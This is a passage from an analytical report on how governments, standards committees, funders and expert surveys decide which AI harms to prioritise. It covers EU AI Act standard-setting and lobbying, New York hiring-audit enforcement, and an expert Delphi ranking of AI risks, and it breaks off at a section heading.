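Evidence of compliance has been hard to find even for the categories that remained. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, decided that it doesn't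 apply, or doesn't use such a tool.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department, which is responsible for it, had received only two complaints. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A compulsory category may therefore have little effect if officials don't look for violations.

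### Who drove the changes

| Change | Who decided | Stated reason | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute drops bias | Technology secretary | Public expectations; other programmes cover bias | Rising security capabilities, but nothing on harm from bias |
| NIST to delete misinformation, diversity and climate | White House | Free speech and objective truth | None on harm |
| CAISI tests for Chinese state narratives | White House | National security and foreign influence | Rates of agreement and downloads, but no estimate of harm |
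| OpenAI drops persuasion | The company | Other policies cover it | No comparison of harms |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | The company | Its research on manipulation | Research on how manipulation works |
| New York narrows its audits | City Council | None in the law | None in the law |

None of the governments or companies in the table published an estimate showing that the category they favoured was expected to cause more harm than the one they dropped or left out. Their decisions can still be right, but critics have no estimate to check. This makes it harder to meet Carpenter and Moss's first condition for proving capture, a testable account of the public interest.

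Ministers and the White House made the three national changes. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and voters can remove them for it, which isn't true of a company that privately secures the priorities it wants. But an administration that told testers to look for a rival state's propaganda and ignore its own would be putting its interests ahead of the public's.

The documents record the reasons people were willing to give. Kyle may have believed that the public wanted a security institute, or he may have wanted to please Washington, or both. Even private letters from a company asking for the change wouldn't prove that he made it because the company asked, since he might have already decided. The advice officials gave him beforehand would help, as would the institute's staffing and budget for work on bias before and after February 2025.

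These cases are also a poor sample. Journalists and campaigners noticed them because somebody objected or because a well-known body was involved. If a company lobbied to remove a category and failed, there may be no change to report. If an institute lets a type of testing lapse without announcing it, there is no before-and-after text to compare. These cases therefore can't show how often priorities change for any particular reason.

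## Studies of who writes AI standards and who influences policy

Committees write the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act mostly in closed meetings, whereas anyone can compare two editions of a company's safety framework. Researchers have therefore studied who attends those meetings and asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. The standards matter especially for discrimination because the chairs of the EU code left that risk largely to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and those rules leave most of the detail to the standards committees.

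### How a harmonised standard is made

Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and asked private standards bodies to supply the technical detail. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems. For example, it requires that the risk remaining after a company takes precautions be "acceptable", but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

The table traces a standard from request to approval. It draws on the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman and on *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's critical investigation of the process.

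| Stage | Who decides | How a harm category can gain or lose weight |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | The request lists the subjects that need a standard |
| Drafting | Working groups of JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Experts choose the starting text, the definitions and the tests |
| Public enquiry and vote | National standards bodies | Comments can change a test, and votes can block a draft |
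| Assessment | The Commission | Officials can refuse a standard that falls short of the Act |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission | Companies that follow the standard now get the presumption that they comply |
| Formal objection | National governments or the European Parliament | The Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation |

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers. Each national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, has a "mirror committee" that agrees on a national position, and national delegations cast the votes. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a right to take part but no vote.

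A draft standard that recommends testing a hiring tool for age bias gives that harm much less weight than one that requires the test, because only requirements help a company earn the presumption of compliance. Even a requirement may cover only a procedure. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the Observatory that a company could complete every step for finding and reducing bias in its data and still sell a harmful system.

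The Commission's review could also lead drafters to favour measurable harms. Its checklist asks for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. This requirement guards against vague standards, but such tests are easier to write for a hiring tool's selection rates than for the loss of dignity that constant monitoring can cause at work.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part. They found a few more through profiles written for talks and conferences.

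| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields including telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, which gave those companies roughly as many representatives as civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. The Observatory concludes that the largest technology firms dominate the committee, but these figures alone do not show that. The case that those firms' influence far exceeds their numbers rests mainly on interviews.

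The list is also incomplete. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If the true number was 200 and everyone on the list was a member, the researchers missed 57 people. The share from companies and consultancies could then be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 57 came from them, to 68 per cent, if all did. The Observatory sees no reason to expect one group to advertise its membership more than another, but consultants might, since membership could help them attract clients.

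A JTC 21 task group got a different result when it surveyed members about their backgrounds in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members replied or who counted as independent.

Both counts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. In the Observatory's list, 45 per cent of people are from outside companies and consultancies, and adding the consultants to that group raises it to 62 per cent. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants work for.

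National committees matter because they hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. Civil society accounted for 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. These figures are more reliable than those for JTC 21 because they come from membership information rather than LinkedIn. But few national bodies publish such information, and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

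### What a headcount misses

Consultants in JTC 21 meetings give their name and country but do not have to say publicly who is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and their clients may or may not include AI developers or those developers' customers. Some of the Observatory's sources said that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

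Multinationals can also join the national body of every country where they have a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, and then discovering that "they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country.

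Most committee members do little of the writing. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If those five all worked for developers, the committee could still produce a draft that reflected developers' priorities, even if half its members came from civil society. Companies with an internal policy can submit it as a starting text, and they will find it cheaper to comply with a standard that resembles it.

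The Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. One JTC 21 expert thought the role still carried influence, because a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object.

Other leadership posts went to groups that represent weaker interests. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members told the Observatory they were making a difference in the working groups.

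The Observatory interviewed more than ten people, several of them anonymous and several from organisations that want stricter rules. Their accounts are good evidence of how influence can work, but not of how often it succeeds. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, supported part of these accounts, saying that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups and that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

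### Whether membership changes the text

The best-documented dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

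The standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In an invented example, bias in a hiring tool would cost rejected applicants €1 million in lost wages. Fixing it would cost the company €200,000, and leaving it would cost €50,000 in expected fines. A company managing its own risk would leave the bias in place, while one managing the risk to applicants would fix it. Defining risk as risk to the organisation can therefore give discrimination less weight, even if it stays on a list of risks.

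The attempt failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission separately judged the international standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk. The dispute still delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Their suspicion is hard to test, because a sincere disagreement can take just as long to settle.

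In this case, companies pushed for a particular text and officials stopped them, so a count of members would have poorly predicted the result. International drafts may have more influence where nobody objects. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company.

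The economist Timothy Simcoe measured the effect of membership more directly in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. He linked a slowdown in standard setting between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts that arose as the internet became a business. The study supports the idea that commercial interests can delay a committee, but it doesn't show that they weaken protections, since internet protocols seldom involve choosing between harms.

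A similar study of JTC 21 would match each change in a draft to the affiliation of the person who proposed it. Outsiders can't do this at present because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer.

### The Commission's defence

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the standard-setting process open, balanced and accountable. Anjinho opened an inquiry with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She accepted that the committee's work went beyond engineering, since CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of rights.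 She also cited a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

The Commission replied that it checks the work before, during and after drafting. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft the standards.

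In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission will also do the final assessment itself. It had used Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but told the Observatory that the firm, which also had people on the AI standards committee, would not assess the AI standards.

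These checks can stop a standard that conflicts with the Act, as they did with the international definition of risk, but they are less useful when several possible standards would comply. Suppose one draft requires employers to investigate a hiring tool if women's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of men's, and another sets the threshold at 60 per cent. If both fit the Act's vague wording, the Commission has little ground to reject the weaker one, because it accepts that it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the law.

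BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes making laws specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. Legislators would then have to agree on the difficult numbers themselves, a task they may have been glad to avoid.

The Commission also defended industry's presence, saying that turning the law into specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the result. The Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

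This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could contribute just as much knowledge if the public knew who employed them. The Commission said that it held no list of affiliations, because the committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert. It also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

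### The Ombudsman's decision

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* said that the Commission's reply had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups, but that important questions about transparency remained. Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had settled the public's right to see approved standards, but not whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho's staff then asked to meet Commission officials to discuss what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

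Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three grounds: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of the finished standards was meaningful and covered their substance, and it was working to increase civil society's part in the process. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the call for more openness.

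The decision weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committee. But maladministration concerns how an EU institution does its job, so Anjinho did not rule on whether companies had shifted a standard away from the public interest or whether the standards give each harm the right weight. The Commission could monitor carefully and still approve a standard that experts from a few companies had shaped.

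In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). It would speed up standards development and increase the representation of smaller companies, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). Adding small companies could raise industry's share of the seats while reducing the influence of the largest firms, which is another reason to be careful with a single figure for "corporate" members.

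### Interviews and news reports about lobbying

Companies also try to influence policy outside the committees. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might capture American policy on general-purpose AI. These were the channels they named most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
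| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers consider. It bears most directly on harm categories, because nobody has to argue against including a harm that policymakers never consider. The experts also worried that rules, even strict ones, could overemphasise some policy goals at the expense of others.

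The table shows how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting may have come up most because it is common, or because the term is broad enough to cover many kinds of influence. Seventeen experts can't represent the whole field, and those who read the same articles and attend the same events may repeat one another's impressions. The informational cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe could therefore affect views about lobbying as well as views about harm.

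Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the accountability of AI companies, and her colleagues worked from published reports instead, and identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. Anyone can check their coding against the articles, which isn't possible with confidential interviews. But journalists are more likely to write about lobbying that caused a dispute than about lobbying that achieved nothing, and some of the most effective lobbying may never become public. The average of about two and a half instances per article is therefore a poor measure of how much of AI policy companies have captured.

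News articles also rarely contain the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require, so collections like this are most useful for finding cases worth investigating.

### Who pays the evaluators

Money can influence priorities before anyone drafts a standard or runs a test, because it determines who can take part. Experts in JTC 21 typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. Microsoft co-hosted one of the committee's plenary meetings at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

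The EU funds some of the opposing groups. For work on all kinds of standards, not only AI, it gives an average of €1.65 million a year to small businesses' representatives, €1.37 million to consumers' representatives, €833,000 to environmental groups and €366,000 to trade unions. A Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of these organisations' costs of taking part, though Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation described the AI work as a full-time job. The environmental coalition gets more than twice as much as the unions but has mostly monitored the AI standards, while the unions lead a task group.

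Evaluators outside the standards system face a similar problem, since developers have both the money and the models. METR, a non-profit testing organisation, has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but some have given it free access to models and computing credits, so it still depends on them. An evaluator that needs early access may hesitate to test for a harm that the developer would prefer not to have examined.

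In January 2025 the research institute Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. The episode shows that a developer can pay for a test of its own models without most users of the results knowing. However, FrontierMath does not test for harm, and the episode is not evidence that OpenAI distorted a safety priority.

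Philanthropic money raises the opposite worry, that it gives too much weight to catastrophes. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Coefficient Giving is a large American funder and a major supporter of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as bias.

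The funder says it chooses causes by their importance, their tractability (how much progress money can buy) and their neglectedness (how little others are spending). By that reasoning, a funder can believe that discrimination does great harm and still give its next grant to work on loss of control. Rauh and colleagues' count gives this reasoning some support, because by the end of 2023 representation and toxicity already had far more evaluations than most other risk areas.

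The argument needs updating as others' spending changes. By 2025 the EU code, the UK institute and several developers had made catastrophic risks a priority, so those risks were less neglected. A funder that kept the same priorities would need better evidence that those priorities were still more important or tractable than the alternatives.

Influence is also hard to separate from selection. A foundation worried about engineered pandemics will give grants to people who already share that worry, and their work would probably have covered biological weapons without the money. A better test would compare which harm categories the same evaluators chose before and after a grant, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. If only the successful applicants moved towards the funder's preferred harms, the money probably caused the change.

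## Surveys that rank AI harms

The people who set priorities for AI evaluation rarely publish estimates of how much harm each category of risk is likely to do. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland tried to fill that gap by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

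They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw the group's results and comments, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Anonymity protects people who hold unpopular views, so it should weaken the reputational part of what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade. It doesn't prevent the informational part, because an expert who is unsure may still move towards the group's view.

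### How 100 points become one score

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately left these efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined new laws and another a few company guidelines.

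The researchers then turned the points into a severity score from 1 to 5:

severity score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm and p₅ the probability of catastrophe. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. The score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

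This score treats every step up the scale as equal, so it does not measure expected harm. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. On the study's own money scale, the second risk's expected loss would be at least 500 times as large. The probability of catastrophe is therefore worth reading alongside the score.

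### What the experts ranked highest

The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores. All figures except those in the last column are for business as usual.

| Risk | Severity score | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
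| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation has its own category.

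Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports estimates of 17 per cent for environmental harm and 14 per cent for governance failure. It is also the source of the 7 per cent figure for false information. Environmental harm therefore ranks above competitive dynamics for likelihood of catastrophe, though it is outside the top five for severity.

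With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and power centralisation. Competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points and environmental harm by five. The experts may have thought competition easier to restrain than energy use, but Saeri and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not ask which measures would work. The ranking therefore can't show where an extra month of testing would prevent the most harm.

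The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among economic sectors, they thought information, finance and national security the most exposed. This resembles the pattern in Stigler's theory of regulation, with a few well-organised developers and a large, scattered public.

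### Why the order is uncertain

The top four scores differ by 0.02 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The five intervals for catastrophe all include the range from 16.9 to 18.1 per cent. This overlap gives an evaluator little reason to put dangerous capabilities ahead of power centralisation, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

Different people also rated different risks. Experts scored only the subjects they said they knew, so 163 qualified to rate lack of transparency and only 34 to rate environmental harm. Specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic than cybersecurity specialists, environmental harm will rank too high even if every expert answers honestly.

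One question avoids this problem, because all 272 experts could answer it for all 24 risks. When asked which three risks concerned them most, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent power centralisation and 22.1 per cent disinformation and influence. Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (the breakdown of a shared sense of what is true) each got 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity.

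The categories overlap as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics could contribute to the same attack if a developer skipped safety tests to beat a rival. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." An evaluator who used the scores as weights and added them up could count one attack three times.

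The ranking also depends on how the repository divides the risks. Slattery and colleagues built the repository, and they include all five members of the Delphi study's core team. The repository separates false information from disinformation but puts cyberattacks and nuclear weapons in one category. If each weapon had its own category, the same fears could have filled several places in the top five. The severity scale also had no column for harm to AI systems, and the researchers say AI welfare's low rating doesn't mean the experts thought it unimportant.

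### Whether so many catastrophes can be this likely

If eighteen risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and think the risks are probably correlated. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also said the figures should not be combined into a single one. But the combined figure could not be lower than the highest single one, 21.5 per cent, even if every catastrophe on the list turned out to be the same event.

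Some coverage made the results sound deadlier than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with the prospect of millions of deaths and put the odds of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm at one in five. The article explained further down that a financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe. So did a global loss of privacy or a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the most severe one, so a catastrophe in any one of ten areas was enough. The catastrophes behind the 18 per cent estimate for power centralisation may therefore involve very few deaths.

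The question's wording also let experts count harms that would happen without AI. Commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may be associated with the dangers only because people now use it almost everywhere, and may not have increased them. One of the panel's experts similarly asked whether the scale measured all harm involving AI or only the harm that would not have happened otherwise. For example, if cybercrime was going to cost $120 billion anyway and criminals now use AI for most of it, one expert might call that an AI catastrophe, while another might count only the increase.

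Saeri and colleagues cite research in which forecasters with good track records gave extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than subject experts did. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The gap is smaller than it looks, because those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths. The researchers also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a wide range, since an estimate of 21 per cent would fall within it even if the true probability were 3 per cent.

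An average can also hide deep disagreement. In a hypothetical survey where 75 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and 25 put it at 80 per cent, the mean is 21.5 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts in their study diverged sharply over catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

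The researchers warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, so it is hard to take them as literally as the team does in some of its own statements. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. Engineers in those industries can check many of their estimates against records of failed parts and accidents. Most of the 24 AI risks have no such record, so an estimate of 10 per cent is a reason to investigate a risk but a poor basis for a precise threshold.

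### Who chose the experts and who paid

The research team recruited panel members by inviting people from its own database and asking participants to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people it approached in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial contributions to research on it. People who choose a career in AI risk and then volunteer for a survey about it probably worry about AI more than other experts do.

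About 45 per cent of the panellists who named an employer worked at universities, and 24 per cent worked at other research organisations. Only nine people worked for frontier AI companies, too few to sway the result by numbers alone. Nearly four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, and 68 per cent were men.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the analysis. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel, too few to change an average much. There is no evidence that the bank asked for responsibility to be placed on the companies that build AI systems. A bank that buys those systems might favor that view, but many people without that interest hold it too.

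Critics of an earlier expert survey by the research group AI Impacts also raised concerns about its funding. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker linked to a movement that has backed campaigns on existential risk. Some researchers suggested that this funding had influenced how AI Impacts framed the survey's questions. A survey funded by a bank is less open to that criticism, but the bank's money doesn't make the panel more representative.

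Other groups of experts can give different answers. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about a survey that Nature had covered, contrasts the 3 per cent in its title with the prominence of existential risk in the media. That figure is not comparable with the Delphi study's 21.5 per cent, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than the end of humanity. The panels also differ, since many people who build AI systems never study their risks. The same post describes a survey by Severin Field in which 111 AI experts fell into two clusters. If experts are divided this way, whoever recruits a panel can change its ranking by inviting more people from one cluster.

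### What the public worries about

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts the same questions. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about four possible effects of AI.

| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
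| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Pew's experts and the public agree closely on inaccurate information, which the Delphi panel also ranked in its top five. They disagree most about jobs, where the Delphi panel seems closer to the public, since inequality and unemployment was one of the five risks it kept above 10 per cent even with mitigations. Expert opinion about a harm therefore depends on which experts a survey recruits. Pew recruited people who had written or presented at AI conferences, whereas the Delphi team wanted specialists in risk.

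A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 found similar worries. Seventy-seven per cent feared that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, 71 per cent feared that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 per cent were concerned about the electricity it needs. The Delphi panel shared some of these worries, ranking disinformation third among its concerns and environmental harm among the most likely catastrophes.

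Public concern and official priorities differ most clearly on biased decisions. In Pew's survey, more than half of the public and more than half of the experts were highly concerned about bias, but the EU code made discrimination an optional risk to assess, and the UK institute stopped focusing on bias. Pew surveyed Americans, so its results can't refute Peter Kyle's claim that the British change matched public expectations, but they show why that claim needed evidence.

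These polls are a weak guide to how to weight harms. People could say they were very concerned about every item, and they chose from the pollster's list. Pollsters also didn't ask how likely each harm was or how many people it would affect. As Slovic's work on risk would suggest, someone who worries about biased hiring may be judging how unfair it is rather than how often it happens. A poll that gave people 100 points to divide among harms would be more useful to an evaluator, because respondents would have to take points from one harm to give more to another.

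### Experts' rankings and the compulsory lists

The four risks that the EU code requires signatories to assess match only part of the Delphi panel's ranking. The table uses the probabilities of catastrophe under business as usual.

| Risk | Probability | Compulsory in the EU code | What a test of a model can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Mostly, spread across the four risks | Many of the capabilities themselves |
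| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Yes | How much help a model gives an attacker |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | No | Very little |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | Yes, as loss of control | Some warning signs |
| Environmental harm | 17% | No | Energy use, if the developer provides data |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | No | Nothing directly |
| False information | 12.8% | No | How often a model gets facts wrong |
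| Inequality and unemployment | Above 11% | No | Which tasks a model can do |

The main company frameworks are similar, covering biological and chemical weapons but not the environment. The official lists therefore match the expert panel's views on attacks and dangerous capabilities, but leave out several harms that the panel considered about as likely to end in catastrophe.

Some of the agreement between the Delphi panel and the EU code may come from shared membership. Anka Reuel helped write the code's chapter on safety and security and also took part in the Delphi study. People in this field also read the same papers and move between the same institutions, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence that either the panel or the code is right.

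The limits of testing are a good explanation in the case of power centralisation. An evaluator can test whether a model writes good software, but not whether three companies will end up owning most of the software industry, which depends on prices, patents, investment and competition law. Saeri and colleagues say that safeguards on individual models can't resolve such dynamics, which belong to competition policy, labour protections and governance. Inequality raises the same difficulty, since a test can show which parts of an accountant's job a model can do but not who will keep the money saved. Governance failure is an even stranger subject for a compulsory test, because a government would be ordering developers to assess the government.

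Capture theory predicts the same omissions. Large developers would gain from a concentrated market, so they have little reason to want regulators to measure concentration. Because both explanations fit, the absence of power centralisation from the lists is not evidence for one over the other.

Evaluators can measure both environmental harm and false information to some extent. Developers know how much electricity their data centres use, and researchers can check a model's answers against known facts. Difficulty of measurement therefore doesn't explain why both are optional.

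The EU chairs' legal argument is more convincing for false information than for environmental harm. They wanted risks specific to the most capable models, and weak chatbots also get facts wrong, often more frequently than strong ones. Training the largest models, however, takes enormous amounts of computing. The chairs could reply that data centres use electricity for many other purposes and that no single model is likely to cause an environmental catastrophe. A developer that wanted to avoid publishing its energy use would welcome that reply, but environmental harm was already optional in the code's first draft, so there is no later deletion to trace to lobbying.

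The Delphi study only weakly supports returning discrimination to the compulsory list. The panel did not place discrimination in its top five for severity or for concern. But discrimination could reach the highest level of the severity scale only as "systemic oppression at global scale", which is hard to imagine one hiring tool causing, while a cyberattack could reach that level through financial losses alone. If thousands of employers each unfairly rejected a few hundred people, experts might have disagreed about whether to rate one employer's conduct or the combined harm.

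## Cost-benefit disputes over how to compare harms

On the Delphi study's severity scale, a million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophes. Anyone who ranks unlike harms has to compare them in some such way, and governments often use cost-benefit analysis to do it. An analyst estimates what a rule would cost and what harm it would prevent, converts both into money and compares the totals. An AI evaluator could use the same method to decide whether another month of testing would do more good on fraud or on cyberattacks.

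### How analysts put harms on one scale

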